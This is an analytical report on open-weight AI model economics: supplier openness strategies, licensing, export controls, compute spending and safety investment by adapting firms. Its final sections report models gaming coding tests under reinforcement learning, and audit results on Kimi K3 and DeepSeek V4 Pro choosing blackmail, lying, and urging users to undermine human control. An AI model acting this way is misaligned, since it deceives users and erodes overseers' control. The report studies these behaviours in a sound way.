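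The established supplier first sets a fee w for each unit of use and a level of openness η. Openness includes access to weights, documentation, training tools and the right to modify the model. The adapting firm then decides how much to adapt, Q. More adaptation makes a better product, which customers use more, and the model sets use equal to Q. If the firm earns θ per unit of use and c measures how costly adaptation is, its best choice in the first period is

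Q = (1 + η)(θ − w) / 2c

So openness and a low fee both encourage adaptation. Openness also has a cost for the supplier, because some of the published tools and methods make it easier to adapt the competitor's model later. But what a firm learns by using a model makes it cheaper to keep adapting that model. The strength of this learning is k. In the second period both suppliers charge the low fee, and the adapting firm stays with the established one if

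kQ ≥ η

In words, what the firm has learned about the old model must be worth at least as much as the help that openness gives to the new one. The supplier then has three possible strategies:

- Harvest: charge a high fee, open the model fully and accept that the firm will leave.
- Defend: charge the high fee but restrict openness enough to keep the firm.
- Dominate: charge a low fee so that the firm uses the model heavily and learns enough to stay, even though the model is fairly open.

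The table shows one case of each, calculated from the paper's formulas with its illustrative values: θ = 5, c = 1, a fee of 0.5 or 2.5, and a maximum openness of 1.5.

| Strategy | Learning (k) | Fee | Openness | Adaptation, first period | Adaptation, second period | Supplier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| Defend | 0.22 | 2.5 | 0.38 | 1.7 | 7.8 | 8.2 |
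| Dominate | 0.26 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | 13.6 | 9.5 |

With these values, the supplier moves from Harvest to Defend when k reaches about 0.19 and to Dominate at about 0.24. Openness therefore falls sharply and then rises again as learning gets stronger.

### When forced openness backfires

If a government requires full openness, a supplier using Harvest changes nothing. A supplier using Defend has to open its model but keeps its fee the same, so adaptation in the first period rises from 1.7 to 3.1.

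By contrast, a supplier using Dominate raises its fee from 0.5 to 2.5, because with full openness it can't keep the adapting firm and has no reason to charge a low fee. The model was already nearly fully open at k = 0.26, so the rule adds little openness. But the higher fee reduces what the firm keeps from each unit of use from 4.5 to 2.5, and the firm cuts adaptation from 5.4 to 3.1. Adaptation in the second period rises only from 13.6 to 14.1. Total welfare, which is users' benefits plus the three companies' profits, falls by about 3%. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

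In this example, a slightly lower k avoids the trap. At k = 0.25, adaptation still falls in the first period, from 5.1 to 3.1, but it rises in the second from 12.9 to 14.1, and welfare increases by 6%. The rule does harm only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the upper limit of the cases the model covers.

The trap can also disappear if the firm can apply what it has learned to another supplier's model. Firms such as Cursor and Harvey can largely do this because their data, tests and practice environments carry over to a new base model. A rule requiring openness would probably harm such firms less than the worst case suggests.

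A subsidy can backfire in a similar way. In another of the paper's examples, the government pays 0.5 for each unit of use. For some values of k, the supplier responds by raising its fee from 0.8 to 2.5 and restricting openness. The adapting firm then pays 2.0 net of the subsidy, up from 0.8 without it.

The model assumes that suppliers' base models don't improve, so it can't show whether an openness rule would leave a supplier with too little money to train a better one. It also assumes that the supplier controls the price of using its model. Moonshot has much less control over price when dozens of hosts can run the same weights, and its K3 licence is partly an attempt to regain that control.

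### Why a supplier might refuse to release at all

In Xu and colleagues' main model, the supplier always offers its AI model. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) also has a developer and a firm that adapts the developer's model, but it lets the developer withdraw and adds a regulator that sets a minimum level of openness and a penalty for developers that fall short.

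In their economic model, a developer with a closed model gets a negotiated share of the revenue. A developer with a fully open model can't charge for use and benefits only through its reputation. It must also pay to document the model and manage its risks, which costs more for a stronger model.

An example with invented values shows how much the strength of the model matters. Suppose the developer's share and the reputation benefit are each worth half the revenue, and running the model costs a tenth of the revenue. A weak model, with a starting performance of 0.2, earns its developer about 0.13 if fully open and 0.08 if almost closed, so the developer would open it without any rule. A strong model, with a performance of 1, loses its developer 0.28 if fully open and earns 0.40 if almost closed.

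If the regulator demanded full openness and set the penalty above 0.40, the developer of the strong model would lose money whether or not it complied, so it would not release the model. Requiring openness of only 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 would work better, because the developer would earn 0.17 by complying and any penalty above 0.23 would persuade it to comply.

This fits the pattern Qiu and colleagues describe, in which weaker models tend to be more open. Moonshot is an obvious exception. In November it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) describes as the largest open-source model in the world. Unlike an open developer in Qiu and colleagues' theory, Moonshot can charge hosts for its models. Licence fees are a cost to firms that adapt the models, but they may also be why strong models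 stay available.

Regulation could discourage this compromise. Qiu and colleagues write that the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some disclosure duties but denies the exemption to products that make money. A developer that charges hosts might therefore have to choose between the fee and the exemption.

### Releases that have stopped, and some that resumed

Meta released Llama's weights through 2025, then launched Muse Spark in April 2026 only through its own apps and a paid service. It published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October. A firm that had built on Llama could have moved to another open-weight model in the meantime.

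Alibaba also kept its best models closed for a time. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* lists three closed releases, Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3.7-Max, while smaller Qwen models remained free. The article suggests that Alibaba wanted more revenue from its top models. Alibaba then released Qwen3.8-Max with the new conditions. BestHub describes a stricter licence from another Chinese developer, MiniMax, whose M2.7 model is free mainly for personal, academic and non-profit use.

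DeepSeek still uses the permissive MIT licence for most of its weights, but may hold back its strongest models. Under a policy it published on 3 December, DeepSeek must approve the release of a model's weights separately, even if it has already approved the model for its own website. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that DeepSeek will compare each new model with the best open and closed ones on four kinds of risk, including cyberattacks. If the model matches the leading closed models on any of them, DeepSeek will release the weights only if it can document a safety margin.

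This could become a problem for adapting firms just as open models catch up. A model that excels at finding and fixing bugs is likely to be good at hacking too, so DeepSeek might offer its best coding model only through its own paid service. But the policy leaves a lot to expert judgement, and DeepSeek hasn't yet shown how strict it will be.

The Chinese government may also restrict releases. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they would cover models deployed overseas but not access through websites, apps or paid interfaces. The controls would therefore favour foreign firms that rent Chinese models over those that want to run their own copies.

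However, the proposal includes simpler licences for open-source exports, and Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) says technology already released as open source would be exempt. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad.

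Z.ai also released the GLM-5.3 weights while the proposal was open for comment (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026). *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) reads the proposal as a sign that the government can stop the supply but doesn't want to do so now. In July, Chinese officials had already discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to AsiaOne.

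### How far suppliers depend on American models and chips

Some American officials argue that Chinese suppliers can afford to give models away because they copy expensive American ones. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, threatened sanctions, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*).

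Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance and credits original changes to the model's architecture. Reuters reported in November, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks with the US government. In the report, an American official calls distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

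Nobody has published evidence that settles whether Moonshot's progress comes mainly from distillation or from its own research, and the answer matters a lot to adapting firms. If it comes mainly from distillation, open models will fall further behind when frontier developers get better at preventing it. An adapting firm would then depend on Anthropic and OpenAI even if it never paid them. If Moonshot's own research matters more, blocking distillation would slow it down only a little.

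Sanctions could have a faster effect. They would probably stop American hosts from paying Moonshot, and most hosts can't legally sell access to K3 without an agreement with the company. A firm that rents K3 from a host could therefore lose access quickly. A firm with its own copy of the weights would be safer, but might still need legal advice before using them.

Chips are the other weak point. According to Fortune, Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said earlier this year that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to focus on efficiency. Kratsios alleges that Moonshot also obtained servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and used such chips in Thailand, possibly for training.

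A US rule that took effect on 19 November makes it harder for Chinese companies to use foreign data centres. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply these companies with significant computing power, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to foreign data centres completely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

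Slower releases would increase the average lag even if each new model were no further behind at release. Kimi K3 was about three months behind the closed leaders when it came out. If Moonshot released a similarly competitive model every six months and no other supplier did better, the lag would grow from three months to nine before each new release, averaging six. With a year between releases, it would grow to 15 months and average nine. A supplier with less computing power would probably also release models that were further behind from the start.

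### What an adapting firm loses if releases stop

On the first day, an adapting firm would still have its weights, data and harness, and its model would do the same work at about the same cost. The firm might save money for a while, because it would have no new base model to retrain. Its hosting bill could rise later if other customers left and its host stopped offering the old model as a shared service.

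If Chinese developers alone stopped releasing open-weight models, American ones would limit the damage. But the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, is about 12 weeks further behind the leading closed models than Kimi K3.1 Pro is. A firm that already had Kimi would gain little by switching to Ergo and would have to wait for a better American release.

If every supplier stopped releasing open-weight base models, their lag behind closed models would grow by a month every month. If closed models kept up their recent pace on the index Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro would go from 31 points behind the best of them to about 155 points behind after a year.

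A customer-service company could probably manage with that for some time, because most questions about refunds and passwords won't get harder. A coding company would have trouble much sooner, since its customers care about the latest improvements and can easily switch. As the quality gap grew, its old model would also become less useful in negotiations, and frontier developers could charge it more.

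## What adaptation does to spending on computing power

As long as Moonshot and other suppliers keep releasing strong open-weight models, they also affect how much frontier developers spend on computing power. If a cheap model soon catches up, a frontier developer has less time to charge extra for its lead, so training becomes less profitable. But a developer also has a reason to keep training, because it will lose customers if it trains nothing new. Cheaper models also lead people to use AI more, which requires buying more chips to serve them.

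### What a shorter lead does to the case for training

Suppose a frontier developer is deciding whether to spend $10 billion on its next model. The model would earn an extra $2 billion a month, after the cost of serving customers, until an open-weight model matched it. If that took eight months, the developer would earn an extra $16 billion, $6 billion more than it spent. If it took four months, the developer would earn an extra $8 billion, $2 billion less than it spent. On these figures alone, it would train the model only in the first case.

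But cancelling also costs money, because the developer's current model would fall behind and some customers would leave. Suppose the developer would lose $1 billion of existing profit if its followers were slow and $6 billion if they were fast.

| Invented example | Eight-month lead | Four-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Extra profit from the lead | $16 billion | $8 billion |
| Existing profit that the new model protects | $1 billion | $6 billion |
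| Cost of the new model | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Advantage of training over standing still | $7 billion | $4 billion |

The developer now trains in both cases. With a four-month lead, it ends up $2 billion poorer than it is today, but it would be $6 billion poorer if it didn't train. According to Garicano and Saa-Requejo, EMI fell into this trap.

Fast followers could strengthen the reason to train if they raised the cost of not training by more than the $8 billion a firm loses when its lead shrinks by four months. In the example, they raise it by only $5 billion, so the advantage of training falls.

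A shorter lead can also lead developers to train more often. With a four-month lead, a developer that trained a new model every eight months would be ahead only half the time, and it would need a new model every four months to stay ahead all year. That would raise its annual training bill from $15 billion to $30 billion, but its annual premium only from $12 billion to $24 billion. Because the added training would cost $3 billion more than it brought in, the developer would do it only if falling behind between models cost it more than $3 billion a year on top of the lost premium.

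Leads seem to last closer to four months than eight, at least among customers who switch easily. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked models sold through OpenRouter. After a frontier model's first four weeks on sale, its share of revenue typically halved in the next 12 weeks, and about 4% of that share was left after a year. A premium that started at $2 billion a month and halved every 12 weeks would total about $8 billion, the same as four months at the full premium.

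How fast a frontier model loses share depends on the work. Its share of programming tokens halved in nine weeks and its share of role-play in seven months, while its share of translation didn't fall. A model can also lose share without losing much revenue. Revenue on the platform grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year, so the median model still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than at the start.

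Newer models from rivals took about four fifths of the lost share. Those rivals include other frontier developers, so Anthropic's leads would probably be short even without open-weight competition. Zhang and colleagues also find that a single model loses about 96% of its value in a year, but the capability a developer carries into its next models loses only 40–50%. Some of the $10 billion in the example would therefore benefit later models, which makes training more attractive than the table suggests.

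### Why competition can raise or lower investment

Economists have found both effects in other industries. Using data on British firms and their patents, Philippe Aghion and four colleagues reported in 2005 that innovation was highest in industries with moderate competition. In their explanation, when two firms are level, more competition lowers the profit from staying level, so each gains more by pulling ahead. A firm that is far behind may instead stop trying to catch up, because more competition lowers the profit it would make by doing so.

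OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are close enough that competition probably encourages them to invest. It might discourage a smaller developer, and investors seemed to worry about this when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Between 15 and 17 July, shares in Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.ai's GLM models, fell 35% and those of MiniMax fell 17% (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*). Alibaba and Tencent, which also release open-weight models but have large businesses elsewhere, lost about 1%. Zhipu still released the weights of GLM-5.3 three months later.

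*Power Couple?* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI and renewable energy, emphasises the discouraging effect. In its model, a dominant developer has more reason to expand its computing power than developers that share the profits. Nobody knows how much competition would produce the most investment in AI. Aghion's study compared many industries, whereas frontier AI is a single industry with a few firms.

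### Cheaper models and the demand for chips

In January 2025 investors bet that cheaper AI would need fewer chips. DeepSeek had released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on many tests. The company put the cost of training R1's base model at $5.6 million, compared with an outside estimate of $79 million for GPT-4. Nvidia's shares fell 17% between 24 and 27 January.

Over the next 18 months, the bet turned out to be wrong. Taboga reports that people used more open-weight models and more closed ones, and that demand for AI chips did not fall. DeepSeek's figure also made training look cheaper than it was, because it left out earlier research and experiments. When Kimi K3 came out, Nvidia's shares fell by less than 5%. K3 was a weaker threat to chip demand because it was only 29% cheaper to run than GPT-5.6 Sol on a standard set of tests. Other news also moved share prices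 in both periods, so these falls don't precisely measure the effect of either model's release.

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls the growth in use a "classic Jevons Paradox". The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal, because steam power would become worth using for more jobs.

Whether this happens with AI depends partly on why the price fell. Suppose the price of a token halves and customers use 60% more tokens, so their total spending falls by 20%. If the developer accepted a lower margin, each token still takes as much computing as before, and demand for computing rises by 60%. If a more efficient model halved the computing per token, demand for computing falls by 20%.

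Adapting an open-weight model removes the frontier developer's margin and often moves the work to a smaller model. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33–171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones. If all the work moved to the efficient models, people would have to run more than ten times as many agents to keep the same chips busy.

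So far use has grown fast enough. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put growth in demand for tokens at about tenfold a year in June, and growth in the world's capacity to supply them at three- to fourfold. After releasing K3, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers for a time because it lacked the capacity to serve them all.

### What companies have committed to spend

Anthropic, a frontier developer, has committed to spending on computing as far ahead as 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that an amendment to the company's prospectus on 10 November put its purchase and lease commitments at $900.9 billion, almost all for computing. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045.

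After the first year, Anthropic's commitments average about $117 billion a year through 2030. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year, so its annual bill is due to almost triple. Epoch AI calculates that spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

The large cloud companies, which own most of the data centres, have raised their spending plans during 2026. The table uses figures from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

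| Capital spending planned for 2026 | In January | In October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | At least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft's October figure was $5 billion lower than its July figure, but the company blamed late deliveries from suppliers. For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in total.

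Training is also getting more expensive. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. Chips deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year, so costs have grown more slowly, by a factor of 3.5 a year, compared with an older estimate of 2.4. A developer's revenue would have to grow by about 37% a quarter to keep up with these costs, and Anthropic's grew by 47% in the third quarter.

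At that pace, the developer in the earlier example would pay $35 billion for an equivalent model a year later. A premium of $2 billion a month would take 17.5 months to cover the cost, instead of five. With a four-month lead, the developer would need a premium of nearly $9 billion a month. These figures understate a real company's costs if they cover only the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that most of developers' research computing goes to experiments, artificial training data and models they never release.

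### What the spending figures can show

Between January and October 2026, the cloud companies raised their investment plans by at least $80 billion, while open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from under 10% to more than half. If open-weight models strongly discouraged investment, the companies should have cut their plans over that period.

We can't infer from the record total what the companies would have spent without open-weight competition. If that competition had cut their plans by 10%, they would otherwise have planned to spend about $810 billion, and the actual total would still be a record.

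Spending in 2026 is also a weak test, because a very large data centre takes about two years to build and the companies made many of these decisions before open-weight models became so popular. Their October comments about 2027 are better evidence, because they came after Kimi K3 and the price cuts that followed it. But a company with half-finished buildings and signed contracts may keep spending even if it expects lower profits.

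Part of the increase in spending comes from higher equipment prices. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported that chip rental prices had risen by about 30% since the start of the year. Growth is still fast when measured in computing power, which price changes don't affect. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year.

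These totals combine spending on training and serving, so they could keep rising even if frontier developers had become less willing to train. The growth in training costs is more relevant, but it is a trend over several years, which could hide a recent slowdown. This is evidence against a large deterrent effect on total spending, but weaker evidence against one on training.

### From training to serving, and from a few developers to many firms

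Anthropic still uses most of its computing for research. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that the company spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers in the first half of 2026, up 135% from a year earlier. Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for research computing, which is probably too high. Together, the two figures would mean that Anthropic earned only $1.35 for each dollar it spent on computing, but the company says it earns more than $2. Earlier reports suggested that Anthropic would spend about $9 billion on computing in total over those six months, which would leave at most $6.6 billion for research.

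Adapting firms have the opposite mix of spending. Harvey's two-month training run used perhaps $1–3 million of computing, while its model bill for June alone was roughly $37.5 million by the estimate given earlier. Even Cursor, which trains heavily, spent only an estimated $26–35 million on computing for Composer 2. One $10 billion frontier model uses as much computing as about 300 projects of that size, or several thousand of Harvey's.

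If frontier developers trained less, adapting firms' own training would not make up the difference. Total demand for chips would hold up only if serving grew. The work would also be spread across more locations, because Harvey needed only about 150 chips for training and a host can serve its customers from many data centres. A few adapting firms may instead add to frontier training, as Cursor did when it joined SpaceXAI to train a model from scratch.

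Computing power has not yet spread out in this way. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most used less than half. Smaller developers, hosts of open-weight models and systems such as those that recommend social media posts used much of the rest. But OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year, and the world's about threefold. If Anthropic grew as fast as OpenAI and these rates continued, the two companies' combined share would double in about two and a half years. These estimates are tentative and predate Kimi K3 and the autumn's rapid growth in the use of open-weight models.

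### Who loses if the premium shrinks before the contracts end

Anthropic has committed to buying computing power for up to 19 years, but most of its customers have made few commitments to Anthropic. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue that it had yet to earn, just over 1% of what it has now committed to spend. Kahn reports that it is offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend.

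Anthropic's shareholders would bear the first losses. Some of its contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning that it pays even for capacity it doesn't use, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). If cheaper rivals halved Anthropic's revenue from $81 billion to about $40 billion a year, it would fall $30 billion short of its computing bill in the year to September 2027 and about $77 billion short in each year after that. Its $146.6 billion of cash and credit would run out in the spring of 2029.

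This calculation leaves out salaries and assumes Anthropic raises no more money and can't renegotiate. If revenue merely stopped growing at $81 billion, the same reserves would cover the computing bill until the end of 2030. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, with about a 10% chance of demand being even worse (EconoTimes). Buying too little computing power would also be expensive, as Anthropic found when it had to rent $5.0 billion of it on short-term contracts.

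Anthropic has pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, and if it couldn't pay, these cloud companies would bear the loss. Amazon and Alphabet also own large stakes in Anthropic, so they would lose a customer and part of an investment. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, notes that some of the money they invest comes back to them as cloud spending, which makes it hard to tell how much of the demand would exist without the investment.

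The cloud companies have less spare cash to absorb such a loss than they did a year ago. The combined free cash flow (cash left after capital spending) of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell 70% to $62 billion in the year to September. Alphabet has $924 billion of purchase commitments. Its servers generally have useful lives of six years, many times longer than any recent model has kept its lead.

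SpaceX carries more of the risk in its $1.25 billion-a-month contract with Anthropic, which runs until May 2029. According to inter.capital, either side can leave with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could therefore end the contract after paying less than $4 billion more, and SpaceX would have to find another customer for the chips.

If Anthropic lost business to open-weight models, the owner of a data centre it used might quickly find another customer, because those models need chips too. The owner is better protected than a frontier developer against customers changing models. It has more to fear from models that need far less computing, or from people using AI less. Some equipment would be harder to rent out again. Anthropic has committed to up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's own Trainium chips, which could be hard to place elsewhere because many other customers have built their software for Nvidia's.

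Adapting firms would lose least, because most of them pay hosts for what they use and would benefit if unused capacity made chips cheaper to rent. But a host that had signed a five-year contract at $20 a watt would still owe that price, while a new competitor could rent the same capacity for less and charge customers less.

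## What adaptation does to spending on safety

A frontier developer that rents out its model can monitor how people use it, block dangerous requests and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. A firm that adapts an open-weight model takes on much of this work itself, because the supplier has little control after release. The work consists of preventing misuse, such as help with a cyberattack, and making the model reliable, so that an agent doesn't cheat on a task or delete a customer's files.

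### Why each firm may leave safety to the other

Once a supplier has released a model's weights, it can't see who is using them or take them back. It also has far too many users to track. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) counted almost 50,000 sets of adapters on Hugging Face, each trained with LoRA or a similar lightweight method.

An adapting firm can test its own product but knows less about the base model. It may assume the supplier has already tested the model, while the supplier may assume that anyone who sells a product will test it first.

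The supplier of a base model and the firm that adapts it each gain from the other's work on safety. A safer base makes every product built on it easier to sell, and a careful adapting firm protects the supplier's reputation. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models a supplier and an adapting firm that agree how to share revenue and then invest in turn. In this model, some adapting firms improve the technology, some sell it as it is and some stay out of the market. The paper covers investment in performance, but a firm could easily spend heavily on performance and nothing on safety.

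### How a weak safety rule can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, add a regulator that sets minimum levels of safety. In the simplest version, the supplier brings the base to safety level s₀ and the adapting firm raises it to s₁. Revenue equals s₁, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the supplier gets a share δ of the revenue, the two payoffs are

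supplier: δs₁ − s₀²

adapting firm: (1 − δ)s₁ − (s₁ − s₀)²

If they split the revenue equally, each firm adds 0.25 to the product's safety, which reaches 0.50. Suppose a regulator then requires the adapting firm's product to reach 0.49, slightly below its current level. The supplier can now add nothing, because the adapting firm would have to supply the full 0.49 itself and would still earn a tiny profit by doing so.

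The table shows this case and two others, all with an equal split.

| Rule | Supplier adds | Adapting firm adds | Final safety | Supplier's payoff | Adapting firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Product must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Base must reach 0.50 and product 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

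Any safety minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 that applies only to the adapting firm makes the product less safe. A lower minimum has no effect, and a higher one improves safety but leaves the adapting firm with no profit. The result doesn't depend on the equal revenue split. When Laufer and colleagues let the firms renegotiate after the 0.49 rule, the supplier ends up with 88% of the revenue and the product still reaches only 0.49.

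In the last case both firms earn more, even though the rules force them to spend more. Without rules, each firm pays the full cost of the safety it adds but gets only half the extra revenue. They could promise each other to do more, but the adapting firm moves last and would gain by breaking its promise. The rules make the promise believable, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

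The model leaves out harm to people other than the customer, and it assumes buyers will pay more for a safer product. If they would pay only half as much for each unit of safety, the two firms together would provide half as much safety without a rule.

It also assumes that the supplier shares in the product's revenue, while many suppliers of open-weight models get nothing. A supplier with no share has no reason, in this model, to make its base safe. That matters most when safety is cheaper to build into the base than to add later. If building it in costs a quarter as much, the product's safety reaches 0.65 when the supplier gets 10% of the revenue and only 0.50 when it gets none. Licence fees like Moonshot's might therefore encourage suppliers to do more safety work, although Moonshot's fee depends on usage and not directly on safety.

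However, a supplier that was doing little safety work can't cut it by much. With the original costs and a 10% share for the supplier, a minimum imposed on the adapting firm alone backfires only if it is between 0.475 and 0.50. So regulating adapting firms alone is probably less risky for free open-weight models than for models whose developers take a large share.

Laufer and colleagues also simulate firms that choose how much to spend on safety and performance. In these examples, when only the adapting firm faces a rule, the supplier spends on performance alone and leaves safety to the adapting firm.

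### Further training can weaken safeguards

The model's further assumption that an adapting firm can only add to the safety of the base often fails. In 2023 Qi and colleagues reported that further training could weaken a language model's safeguards even when the training examples were harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises later explanations. One is that safeguards mostly affect the first few tokens of a reply and depend on a small part of the model's parameters, so training for another purpose can easily disturb them.

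*JMedEthicBench* (2026) tested models in Japanese medical conversations in which a user keeps pressing for a harmful answer. Further medical training lowered the safety score of Qwen3-8B from 5.60 to 4.50 and that of the larger Qwen3-32B from 6.40 to 4.85. The larger model lost more, so a firm can't assume that a stronger base model will prevent this decline.

A different medical version of Qwen3-8B did worse than its base on every safety measure in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026). For example, it made biased judgments in 13 of 40 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's demographic details, compared with 6 for the base. With so few pairs, that difference could be due to chance.

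Medical training doesn't always make models less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one family of medical models, UltraMedical, was consistently safer than its base models, while three others were less safe than theirs. It concludes that developers can preserve safety by designing the training for it, but shouldn't expect this to happen by itself.

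Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, also got mixed results. They trained four small open-weight models on five harmless datasets and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions after each pass through the data. Safeguards usually weakened during the first two passes and then recovered. By the end, the two models with 8 billion parameters were about as safe as before training, the one with 4 billion was safer, and the one with 1 billion was less safe.

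Some of the apparent damage was a measurement error. Models trained on multiple-choice questions began to answer unsafe questions with a single letter too, and an automated judge labeled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. A firm that relied on the judge's score could spend money fixing safeguards when its real problem was that the model had lost the ability to hold a conversation.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a project for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, recommends training and testing a model several times because the results vary so much. Repeating the process is easy with a small model but hard for Harvey, whose single run took two months.

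### Why reinforcement learning may be safer

Both Cursor and Harvey relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which may damage a model's safeguards less than training on examples does. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied reinforcement learning on maths and coding tasks with answers that software can check. The models' safeguards stayed as strong or improved when tested on five sets of harmful requests.

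Their explanation treats a model as choosing between several ways of answering. If training succeeds fully, the new share of each way is

new share = old share × e^(g/β) / Z

where g is its chance of success, β measures how strongly training holds the model near its starting point, and Z makes the shares add up to one. Training favours whatever succeeds. If safe and unsafe ways of answering succeed equally often, their shares don't change.

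That is plausible for a model that learns maths, since writing correct proofs has little to do with whether the model will write hate speech. It is less plausible when bad behaviour earns a higher score. Suppose a coding model cheats in 10% of attempts and writes a proper solution in the rest. Cheating passes the tests 90% of the time, and proper solutions pass half the time. With β = 0.2, training raises cheating from 10% of attempts to 45%. With β = 1, which holds the model closer to its starting point, cheating rises only to 14%.

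Harvey is also a less certain case because an AI model graded its legal work against a checklist. Unlike a maths checker, which will reject a wrong answer, such a grader can give a high score to a confident but wrong memo.

### Independent tests of Kimi and DeepSeek models

The base models that firms adapt vary a lot in their safeguards. In their July test, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks or developing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). Kimi did not gain full control of its target in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the strongest closed models did so in about 20. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so these results compare the models' capabilities, not their safeguards.

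In August, Ajay Agarwal, an independent auditor, ran a wider set of tests. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service with the same weights hosted by Together AI. Moonshot's version reasoned before answering and had a filter that blocked some requests. The Together AI version did not reason first and had no such filter.

| Test | Kimi K3 from Moonshot | Kimi K3 from Together AI | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
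|---|---|---|---|
| Chose blackmail in an invented scenario | 4% | 22–26% | 98% |
| Honesty when it had a reason to lie (higher is better) | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Tried to persuade users to undermine human control | 7% | 95% | Not given |

An adapting firm that runs its own copy of the weights does not get Moonshot's filter. Safety results from Moonshot's service may therefore be a poor guide to the model the firm will sell. The two versions differed in both filtering and reasoning, so we can't tell how much each affected the results.

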